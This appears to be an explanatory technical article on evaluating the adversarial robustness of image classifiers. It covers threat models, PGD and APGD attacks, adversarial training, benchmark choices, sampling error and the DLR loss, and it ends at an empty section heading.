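# Measuring adversarial robustness on large image classification benchmarks across training budgets

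## Robust accuracy and adversarial training: the basic ideas

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes the pixels of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Researchers usually rate it by its accuracy on images that were not used in training. Adversarial robustness is a stricter requirement that the classifier still return the right label when someone deliberately alters the pixels, within a stated limit, to make it fail. Interest in the subject grew quickly in 2013 and 2014, when several groups showed that networks with excellent test accuracy failed on altered images that people could not tell from the originals.

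The most dependable defense against adversarial examples so far is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training images while the network learns from them. It works only partly, and it multiplies the compute needed for training. A robust accuracy reported in a paper means little by itself because it depends on what the attacker may change and how strong the attack was. A fair comparison between two models must also account for the compute used to train each one.

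### One altered photograph

An adversarial example is an image with a small alteration that makes a network label it wrongly. The best-known one began as a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the photograph to GoogLeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, which labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's loss (the number that training reduces), and moved every value by 0.007 in that direction. On GoogLeNet's input scale, that is about the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can store. A person can't see the change, but GoogLeNet labelled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, as *Adversarial Examples* (2018) recounts.

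Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect of such small changes to the number of pixels. Take a single linear unit, which multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with $\varepsilon = 0.007$ the sum grows by about $1{,}050m$. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, because about as many inputs push the sum up as down. Real networks aren't linear, but the argument explains why a small change has to be chosen carefully to do damage.

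### What the attacker may do

Write $x$ for the image, with $d$ values between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ for the change the attacker adds. A norm measures the size of $\delta$, and two norms dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The perturbation size $\varepsilon$ is the largest norm that the attacker's change to an image may have. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value at once by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. An ℓ2 limit caps the overall length of the change but lets the attacker choose how to distribute it. On a 32 × 32 colour image, an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 permits a shift of about 2.3/255 in all 3,072 values, or a shift of half the full brightness range in a single value. Each limit allows changes that the other forbids. The single-value shift exceeds the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255,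 while a shift of 8/255 in every value has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. Readers therefore can't interpret a robust accuracy without knowing its norm and $\varepsilon$.

The perturbation's norm and maximum size are part of the threat model, which states what a defence is supposed to withstand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. On the standard image benchmarks, the attacker's goal is to cause any wrong label (an untargeted attack) rather than a particular one (a targeted attack). The attacker can make any change of norm at most $\varepsilon$ that leaves a valid image, and knows the whole model, including its weights (the "white-box" setting). Assuming this much knowledge is deliberately generous to the attacker, because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge of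 it also withstands one who knows less, while the reverse need not hold.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that limits of this kind match real threats poorly, since a real attacker might rotate the picture or put a sticker on the object. They defend the convention by arguing that a precise limit makes claims testable, and that a model which fails against tiny pixel changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. The benchmark can therefore expose a weak model, but a good score doesn't show that a model is safe to deploy.

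### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right for every change the threat model permits. With $n$ test images $x_i$, correct labels $y_i$, and $f_c(x)$ for the score the network gives class $c$,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{\delta \in \Delta(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_c f_c(x_i+\delta) = y_i\big],$$

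$$\Delta(x) = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon,\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^d\}.$$

The bracket equals 1 when the prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong, so the minimum is 0 if any permitted change causes an error. Setting $\delta = 0$ for every image gives clean accuracy. Because $\delta = 0$ is always permitted, an image that the network already gets wrong counts as a failure, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

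The denominator in any published figure is worth checking, because some authors call an altered image adversarial only if the network classified the original correctly. A network with 60% clean accuracy and 30% robust accuracy keeps half of its correct answers under attack, so a paper that counts only correctly classified originals would report 50% for the same network.

Robust accuracy is hard to measure because it depends on the worst-case change to each image. Random sampling makes it easy to estimate an average over changes, but it reveals almost nothing about the worst case. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a fault that occurs once in a billion trials. Computing the worst case exactly is also infeasible. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the public leaderboard of that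 name, that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one layer.

Evaluators therefore run an attack, which searches for a harmful $\delta$, and count the images for which it finds none. Anyone can verify a successful attack by running the network on the altered image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the network is robust on that image, because a better attack might succeed. The measured figure is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so when two valid attacks on the same model and images give different figures, the lower one is the better estimate.

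### Projected gradient descent

The workhorse among attacks is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from the image, usually with some random noise added, and repeats one update:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(t)}), y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\nabla_x L$ its gradient with respect to the pixels, $\alpha$ the step size, and $\Pi$ the projection, which moves any value outside the permitted region to the nearest permitted value. The method is called gradient "descent" even though the attack raises the loss. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses typical current settings for training on small images: an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, a step size of 2/255, and ten steps.

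With $\varepsilon = 8$, a colour value of 100 on the 0–255 scale may range from 92 to 108. Suppose the random start puts it at 107.

- Step 1. The gradient for this value is +0.003. Only the sign counts, so the value rises by the full step of 2, to 109. That is outside the range, and the projection returns it to 108.
- Step 2. Every other value in the image has moved too, so the attacker computes the gradient afresh. For this value it is now −0.0004. The value falls by 2, to 106, which is inside the range and stays.

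A value that starts at 252 can rise only to 255, not 260, because the result has to be a valid image. Ten steps of 2 can cross the whole range of 16. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole change if it is too long. The panda attack, known as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), is the special case of one step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image.

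Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports results for an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%. At an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the same network's accuracy fell as the attack's search improved, from 56.1% under FGSM to 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty.

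Mądry and colleagues thought PGD came close to finding the highest loss within the allowed perturbations. They restarted it 100,000 times around each of several test images, found that the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, and conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The conjecture held up fairly well for their own network, but PGD can be badly misleading on other models. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, applied AutoAttack, their fixed sequence of four attacks, to Mądry's CIFAR-10 model and lowered its robust accuracy from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Other defences fared far worse, with one CIFAR-10 model falling from a reported 31.4% to zero. Croce and Hein trace such failures of ordinary PGD to its fixed step size and the loss it usually maximises.

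All of this concerns empirical robustness, which is measured by running attacks on a model. Certified robustness counts only the images for which a mathematical proof shows that no permitted change can cause an error, so it gives a lower bound on robustness. RobustBench ranks models by empirical robustness because certificates often understate robustness considerably. Huang and colleagues still describe certified defences as either slow to run or less empirically robust than adversarially trained models.

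### Training against the attack

Ordinary training looks for network weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image by the worst loss the attacker can cause:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization trains the network on the attacked images. For each batch, the developer runs a few PGD steps on every image against the current weights, then updates the weights using the altered images and their correct labels. Danskin's theorem justifies treating the altered images as fixed during the weight update, provided that the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but experiments provide evidence that the procedure still works, because the loss on attacked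 images falls steadily during training.

The changes made to training images have to be adversarial, because random noise of the same size helps little. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues measured an error rate of 89.4% on FGSM examples for an undefended network, 86.2% after training with random noise, and 17.9% after training on FGSM examples. However, the 17.9% was measured with the same weak attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks trained on FGSM examples at 8/255 had no robustness to PGD, which is why training with several PGD steps became the standard. They also found that a network with too little capacity predicted one class for every image when trained against PGD.

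Each of the $K$ attack steps needs one forward-backward pass (an evaluation of the network and its gradient) to get the pixel gradient, and the weight update needs one more, so adversarial training costs about $K+1$ passes per image where ordinary training costs one. The clock roughly agrees. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, report 780 minutes for ordinary training of a WRN-32-10 on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes for the same network with seven PGD steps, a factor of 6.9. (WRN-32-10 is a WideResNet, a type of convolutional network, with depth 32 and width factor 10.)

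### The benchmarks, and what changes with many classes

Nearly all published comparisons use one or more of four datasets. The table's perturbation sizes for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet come from RobustBench, the set of leaderboards created by Croce and colleagues. They did not set up a leaderboard for Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, so the table gives the perturbation size that papers customarily use.

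| Dataset | Classes | Training images (per class) | Evaluation images | Resolution | Usual ℓ∞ ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 (5,000) | 10,000 | 32 × 32 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 (500) | 10,000 | 32 × 32 | 8/255 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 100,000 (500) | 10,000 | 64 × 64 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 1,281,167 (732–1,300) | 50,000 | usually 224 × 224 | 4/255 |

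The ImageNet-1K counts come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The organisers never released the competition's test labels, so researchers normally evaluate on the 50,000 validation images, as *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) notes.

Most of the evidence in this field comes from CIFAR-10, the benchmark least like the others. An untargeted attack can succeed with any of nine wrong labels on CIFAR-10 and any of 999 on ImageNet. Some of ImageNet's wrong labels are very close to the right one, since its classes include 120 breeds of dog. Making a network mistake one terrier breed for another counts as a full success, just as making it mistake a terrier for a lorry does. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) reports that, of 4,210 adversarial examples made from pictures of primates, 54.7%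 were classified as another primate, and about two thirds were assigned a class already among the network's top five predictions. Low robust accuracy on ImageNet therefore partly reflects confusion between similar classes.

CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, which leaves 500 images per class. Shafahi and colleagues used a 20-step PGD attack to test two WRN-32-10 networks produced by seven-step adversarial training. One was the CIFAR-10 model released by Mądry and colleagues, and the other was a CIFAR-100 model that Shafahi's group trained with Mądry's code. The CIFAR-10 model reached 87.25% clean and 45.84% robust accuracy, and the CIFAR-100 model reached 59.87% and 22.76%. Robust accuracy was therefore about 53% of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 38% on CIFAR-100. Without adversarial training, robust accuracy was 0.00% on both datasets. This comparison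 can't separate the effect of more classes from that of fewer images per class.

Training on ImageNet takes far more compute than training on CIFAR, even before adversarial training multiplies it by $K+1$. A 224 × 224 pixel image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR image, and the training set is more than 25 times as large. Shafahi and colleagues report that one early effort to train adversarially on ImageNet used 128 V100 GPUs and another used 53 P100s.

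## Choosing the perturbation size, the test images and the reference model

Before running any attack, an evaluator must choose the norm and ε, the image preprocessing, the test images, and an undefended model for comparison. Papers have often differed on all of these. *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark for classifier robustness, repeats the field's cliché that no two papers report the same statistics for the same attack, model and set of images. Several of these choices can change a reported accuracy by more than the gap between neighbouring leaderboard entries.

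### Norm and perturbation size

Most current papers follow RobustBench, which sets ε at 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2 on CIFAR, and at 4/255 under ℓ∞ on ImageNet. Croce and colleagues took these values from earlier papers and justify them on the grounds that no permitted change should alter an image's true label. If ε were large enough to turn a cat into a convincing dog, the benchmark would penalize a classifier for correctly labeling the image "dog".

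This argument only sets an upper limit on ε. The exact values used are a convention, and the ImageNet one has changed. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2020) lists three ImageNet defences whose developers targeted 16/255, four times today's 4/255. Results from that period can't be compared directly with RobustBench figures. Even doubling ε from 2/255 to 4/255 lowers the robust accuracy of one ImageNet model trained by Huang and colleagues from 67.44% to 55.53%.

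Some CIFAR-10 work uses ε = 0.031, including the original model trained with TRADES, a widely used adversarial training loss. This looks like a rounded 8/255, but 8/255 is 0.03137 and 0.031 is about 7.9/255, so the attacker has slightly less room. The effect can be roughly estimated from a WRN-28-10 in Huang and colleagues' comparison, whose robust accuracy falls from 88.38% at 2/255 to 67.31% at 8/255, or about 3.5 points for each 1/255. At that rate, the rounding raises measured accuracy by about a third of a point. Neighbouring leaderboard entries often differ by less than that, so a results table should flag any entry evaluated at 0.031. The value is easy to check because AutoAttack prints the largest change it made, which should be 0.03137 for a run at 8/255.

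### Image size and preprocessing on ImageNet

CIFAR images are all 32 × 32 pixels, so there is little to decide about resizing or cropping. ImageNet photographs vary in size, and a common recipe scales the shorter side to 256 pixels and crops the central 224 × 224 pixels. The attack then changes the pixel values of this crop.

Croce and colleagues let each model keep its own resolution and cropping, treating both as design choices, like the architecture. They use 4/255 for every model because an ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately. They concede that this doesn't make the attacker's task fully comparable across models. A 384 × 384 input, for example, has almost three times as many values to change as a 224 × 224 one.

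Resolution matters more under ℓ2, where one limit covers the whole image. Dong and colleagues therefore divide the ℓ2 length by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of values in the image. Their ImageNet limit of $\sqrt{0.001}$ on this scale corresponds to an ordinary ℓ2 length of 12.3 at 224 × 224 and 16.4 at 299 × 299. Unscaled ℓ2 limits can also mislead when compared across datasets. Huang and colleagues use a limit of 2.0 on ImageNet, four times the 0.5 customary on CIFAR-10, but when spread evenly over the image it allows a smaller change per value, 1.3/255 compared with 2.3/255.

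A more basic mistake is to apply ε at the wrong point in the pipeline. Many networks first subtract a mean from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation, which is about 0.225 for ImageNet. If an evaluator applies a limit of 4/255 after that division, the picture itself can change by only 0.9/255. Making the normalisation part of the model and attacking pixel values between 0 and 1 avoids this error.

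Software versions can also affect the result. Croce and colleagues found that the clean accuracy of the same ImageNet model varied by up to 0.16 percentage points, or 8 images in 5,000, between versions of PyTorch and torchvision. They suspected small differences in resizing were the cause, and kept the versions fixed. In 2022 they found that their evaluation on artificially corrupted ImageNet images (with fog or blur, for example) was resizing and cropping images that were already 224 × 224. Correcting this changed the order of the top two models.

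### How many images to test

Attacking all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 is feasible. Croce and colleagues needed 11.8 hours on one V100 GPU to run AutoAttack against a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10. Runs take longer on more robust models because AutoAttack's later attacks skip any image that an earlier one has already broken.

ImageNet's 50,000 validation images are too many for this kind of evaluation. RobustBench uses a fixed set of 5,000, which Croce and colleagues drew at random and whose identifiers they publish. Studies that use ARES, the platform behind the comparison of 55 ImageNet models in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), often use a smaller sample. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four models' accuracies from ARES and confirmed them on the same random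 sample of 1,000 images.

Robust accuracy on a random sample is a proportion, so its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a model with robust accuracy $p = 0.57$, this gives:

| Images tested | Standard error (points) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 53.9% to 60.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 55.6% to 58.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 56.0% to 58.0% |

The attack's own randomness is tiny by comparison. When Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four random seeds on each of four models, the standard deviation was always below 0.02 points. Repeating the attack on the same images therefore gives almost no information about how precise the result is.

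Comparing ImageNet models on different test images can reverse their ranking. Croce and colleagues list the ARES group's Swin-L (a transformer) at 59.56% robust accuracy and its ConvNeXt-L (a convolutional network) at 58.48%. On the sample of 1,000, Reznik and colleagues give 62.3% and 60.1%. Both models also have about 0.8 points more clean accuracy on the smaller sample, which suggests that those 1,000 images are somewhat easier, although sampling error could produce shifts of this size. A reader who took the ConvNeXt-L figure from Reznik and colleagues and the Swin-L figure from Croce and colleagues would see 60.1% against 59.56% and conclude that ConvNeXt-L was ahead, when Swin-L leads on both sets.

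### Comparing two models image by image

The first five entries in Croce and colleagues' ImageNet table range from 59.68% to 58.48%, and the top two are 0.12 points apart, which is 6 images out of 5,000. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 points, but we can still infer something about their order because the models were tested on the same images.

Some images are hard for every model, and a sample that happens to contain many of them lowers all the scores together. This shared luck cancels when the evaluator looks at each image in turn. Let $b$ be the number of images that only model A gets right under attack, and $c$ the number that only model B gets right. Images on which the two agree drop out, and the difference in robust accuracy and its standard error are

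$$\hat d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat d) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

Suppose A scores 58% and B 57% on 5,000 images. If we treat the results as two separate samples, the 1-point difference has a standard error of 0.99 points, so it could easily be chance. But suppose the models disagree on 400 images, with A right on 225 and B on 175. The standard error falls to 0.40 points, and the same 1-point lead is 2.5 standard errors from zero. If they disagreed on 1,500 images instead, the standard error would be 0.77 points and the lead would again be doubtful.

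Two published averages are not enough to work out $b$ and $c$, so an evaluator should save and publish the outcome for every image. This calculation covers only the random variation from which images were in the test, not how much the result would change if someone trained the same method again with another random seed.

### What a single ε and a single norm leave out

Models can rank differently at different perturbation sizes. Dong and colleagues tested eight models on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet with 15 attacks, and plotted accuracy against the perturbation size ε instead of reporting it at a single value. For attacks that work within a fixed limit, they used a binary search to find the smallest ε at which the attack succeeded on each image. The accuracy at any ε is the share of images that need a larger change. They also plotted accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries,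 which shows how quickly a defended model's accuracy falls as the attack continues.

On CIFAR-10, the accuracy curves of two adversarially trained models crossed as the perturbation size ε grew. At 8/255, the TRADES model had 56.8% accuracy against an iterative attack much like PGD, and the model from Mądry's group had 48.3%. TRADES was still ahead at ε = 0.05 but behind at 0.15. Dong and colleagues conclude that a comparison at one setting can't establish that one defence is better than another, and they urge researchers to report whole curves. The crossing is limited support for this, since 0.15 is nearly five times the standard limit and changes that large may put the true label in doubt. TRADES still ranks higher at 8/255, but the crossing shows that this ranking doesn't hold at every ε.

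*Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (2019) proposes a single number that needs no choice of ε, the area between the model's accuracy curve and the flat line of a naive classifier that ignores the image. If accuracy falls in a straight line from its clean value $A$ to the naive level $N$ at perturbation size $S$, the area is $\tfrac12 S(A-N)$. But very different models can have the same area. With ten balanced classes, so that $N = 0.1$, a model with $A = 0.9$ and $S = 0.05$ and a model with $A = 0.5$ and $S = 0.1$ both have an area of 0.02. At ε = 0.05, the first model's accuracy is 10%, the same as the naive classifier's, while the second's is 30%. The curve itself, or robust accuracy at three or four values of ε, is more useful.

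Changing the norm can also reverse the ranking of two models. Huang and colleagues compare a WRN-70-16 with a modified version, RaWRN-70-16, both trained for CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks with 50 million generated images. They also compare two ImageNet models, a ConvNeXt-B and a ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer), both trained against ℓ∞ attacks with the same additions.

| Dataset and model | Clean | Smaller ℓ∞ (2/255) | Standard ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
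|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 93.25 | 89.71 | 70.69 | 69.78 |
| CIFAR-10, RaWRN-70-16 | 93.27 | 89.71 | 71.07 | 68.71 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 76.30 | 67.48 | 56.42 | 47.64 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 76.86 | 67.44 | 55.53 | 55.81 |

*Accuracy in %. Standard ℓ∞ is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The ℓ2 limit is 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 on ImageNet.*

On CIFAR-10, the modified network leads by 0.38 points under ℓ∞ and trails by 1.07 under ℓ2. The ℓ∞ gap is 38 images out of 10,000, which would exceed two standard errors only if the two networks' results differed on fewer than about 360 images, so this pair illustrates a reversal in ranking but does not prove it. The ImageNet pair is far more convincing. ConvNeXt-B leads by 0.9 points under the norm used in training and trails by 8.2 under ℓ2, and the ℓ2 gap is far too large to be sampling error.

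These ℓ2 figures measure how well ℓ∞ training carries over to an attack not used in training, not the best that training can achieve under ℓ2. A WRN-70-16 trained against ℓ2 attacks reaches 84.97% in Croce and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table, 15 points above the ℓ∞-trained one. For RobustBench, Croce and colleagues chose ℓ∞ and ℓ2 threat models that match those used to train the submitted models. An evaluator can sensibly do the same for the headline figure, then test separately under the second norm whether the robustness is specific to the first.

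### An undefended reference for clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and readers can't tell by how much unless the paper also reports the accuracy of a comparable model trained without attacks. In Croce and colleagues' ImageNet table, a robust ResNet-50 has 64.02% clean and 34.96% robust accuracy, while the undefended ResNet-50 has 76.52% and 0.00%. The robust model therefore gains about 35 points of robust accuracy and loses about 12.5 points of clean accuracy.

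In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) argues that robustness papers rarely provide this reference, and supplies one for 186 RobustBench entries. He subtracts several reference values from each model's clean accuracy. Some come from Papers with Code, a site that collected published benchmark results. These are the accuracies of the best undefended model, the median one, and the best as of the year the robust model appeared. Another is the published accuracy of the same architecture after ordinary training.

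| Benchmark | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to same architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 (10) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 (30) |

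On ImageNet, the choice of reference doubles the apparent accuracy loss, from 8.5 to 17.9 points. The larger figure is how much accuracy one gives up by deploying a typical robust model instead of the best ordinary one. It is a poor measure of the loss from adversarial training, because the best ordinary model also differs in size and training data. The 91.0% reference is CoCa, an image-and-text model trained on far more data than ImageNet. Bunzel also computes references restricted to models without extra data, but the best value is the same with and without the restriction on all four benchmarks. On ImageNet, at least, the filter failed to remove a model trained on extra data, and he acknowledges that the site's label for extra data is unreliable. The median is also unreliable, since the ImageNet list runs from 38.1% (models that saw only a few examples per class) to 91.0% and its middle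 depends on who submitted results.

Comparing models of the same architecture is right in principle, but 94 of the 184 matches are approximate. Bunzel found no published figure for WRN-70-16 and substituted the much smaller WRN-40-8, at 95.34%. That is lower than the 96.0% he uses for WRN-28-10, so the larger network is compared with a weaker reference. On CIFAR-100, dropping the approximate matches shrinks the gap from 17.5 to 14.0 points and leaves only ten models. All 30 ImageNet matches count as exact, but some of those models have altered first layers or combine two networks.

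The ImageNet set also seems to include a model that isn't robust. The mean clean accuracy of 73.12% matches Croce and colleagues' table only if all 30 rows are counted, and the last row is the undefended ResNet-50. This would also explain the only ImageNet case in which a "robust" model beats its reference, by 0.39 points, since the table gives the undefended ResNet-50 76.52% and the usual published figure is 76.13%. Without this row, the mean gaps become about 18.0 points to the best model and 8.8 to the same architecture, so the error hardly affects the conclusion.

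A few robust WRN-70-16 models also have higher clean accuracy than their reference on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, but that reference is the smaller WRN-40-8, so they don't show that a model can be made robust without losing clean accuracy either. The largest lead is 0.40 points, for a model trained with extra data that reaches 95.74% clean accuracy. Croce and colleagues note that the same model beats their own undefended network, which has 94.78%, but that network is also smaller, a WRN-28-10.

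Models with the same architecture can still differ in how they were trained. The undefended WRN-28-10 has 94.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in RobustBench and 96.0% in VanillaBench, so the clean accuracy lost to robust training differs by 1.2 points depending on which one is the reference. The cleanest solution is for the evaluator to also train the reference, using the same architecture, data and preprocessing as the robust model but without the attack, and to measure both on the same test images.

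## Attacking a classifier with many classes

After fixing ε and the test images, the evaluator still has to choose an attack. Most current papers use AutoAttack, which runs two improved versions of PGD followed by two attacks that work differently. Its strongest component targets nine wrong labels per image. That covers every wrong label on CIFAR-10 but only a small share of those on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On these larger benchmarks, the evaluator has to ask whether the attack targeted the right nine labels and how much compute a more thorough search would take.

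### Why plain PGD overstates robustness

Ordinary PGD moves every pixel value by a fixed step at every iteration. Croce and Hein tried step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε on well-known robust models for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The loss stopped rising after a few iterations at all but the smallest step sizes, and the smallest ones did no better in the end. The best step size varied across a larger set of models, so an evaluator who uses the same one for every model will overestimate the robustness of some more than others.

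Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, show that a PGD attack often cycles through the same images once it stops making progress. For example, if the loss peaks just outside the permitted region, a fixed step along the boundary overshoots the best permitted point and the next step comes back, so the attack alternates between two images. PGD without momentum always makes the same move from the same image, so once it returns to an earlier image, it repeats the same steps. Doldo and colleagues store a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation and stop when one recurs. This gives exactly the same robust accuracy as the full run.

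With a limit of 1,000 steps of size ε/4, early stopping cut the number of steps by about 90% on four of five ImageNet models and by 42% on the fifth. On CIFAR-100, it cut about 96% of steps for a WRN-70-16 and for XCiT-L12, a vision transformer. It cut less than 2% for two models that blend the outputs of several networks, because PGD rarely cycled on them within 1,000 steps. For half of the images that PGD failed to break on the WRN-70-16, the attack had begun to cycle by step 34, so the remaining 966 steps would have changed nothing. A long run therefore does not guarantee a strong attack. After 1,000 steps, the WRN-70-16 still had 48.19% robust accuracy, while RobustBench lists 42.67% for it under AutoAttack.

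The usual loss is another weak point. Write $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$ (the network's raw score) and $p_i$ for the probability computed from it. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient are

$$\mathrm{CE} = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

If the network is so confident that the computer rounds $p_y$ to 1 and every other probability to 0, all the terms vanish, so the sign of the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it is. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 defence with 81.30% clean accuracy that kept 79.67% under a cross-entropy attack but only 40.22% under AutoAttack. Dividing its logits by a constant, which changes none of its predictions, made PGD far more effective.

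### How APGD sets its step size

Croce and Hein's replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a step of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole permitted range, and halves it when progress stalls. It also adds momentum: each update combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move. For a run of 100 iterations, the rule checks progress at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step if either of these holds:

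- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. At iteration 22, this means fewer than 17 of 22.
- The last check left the step size alone, and the highest loss found so far hasn't improved since.

Each time the attack halves its step size, it resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. At ε = 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255, and three halvings reduce it to 2/255. The attack therefore searches widely at first and then refines the best point it has found.

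This rule alone strengthens the attack only modestly. Across 43 models, mostly for CIFAR-10, attacks using the cross-entropy loss reduced average robust accuracy to 54.84% with the best single PGD setting and 54.00% with APGD. Replacing the loss as well reduced the average to 48.53%.

### The DLR loss

That replacement is the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. Write $z_{(1)}$ for the highest logit, $z_{(2)}$ for the second highest, and so on. Then

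$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} .$$

The numerator is the largest wrong-class logit minus the correct class's logit, and the denominator measures the spread of the top three logits. The loss is negative while the network classifies the input correctly and becomes positive once a wrong class has the largest logit.

Take a network with four classes and logits (6, 4, 1, −2), where the first class is correct. Its lead is 6 − 4 = 2 and the spread is 6 − 1 = 5, so the DLR loss is −0.4. Multiplying all the logits by 10 or 100 multiplies the lead and the spread equally:

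| Logits | DLR loss | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 4, 1, −2) | −2/5 = −0.4 | 0.13 |
| (60, 40, 10, −20) | −20/50 = −0.4 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| (600, 400, 100, −200) | −200/500 = −0.4 | 1 × 10⁻⁸⁷ |

All three networks make the same prediction and are equally easy to attack. But 10⁻⁸⁷ is far below the smallest positive number single precision can represent, so a cross-entropy attack on the third network gets a gradient of exactly zero. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the DLR loss either, because the loss contains only differences between logits.

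The targeted version tries to make one chosen wrong class $t$ win:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac12\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)} .$$

For the same logits, the denominator is 6 − (1 − 2)/2 = 6.5. The loss is −2/6.5 = −0.31 when the second class is the target and −5/6.5 = −0.77 when the third is. The new denominator is necessary because, with the old one, the loss for the third class would be −5/5 = −1 however the logits changed, and the attack would have no gradient to follow.

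### Four attacks in sequence, and what they cost

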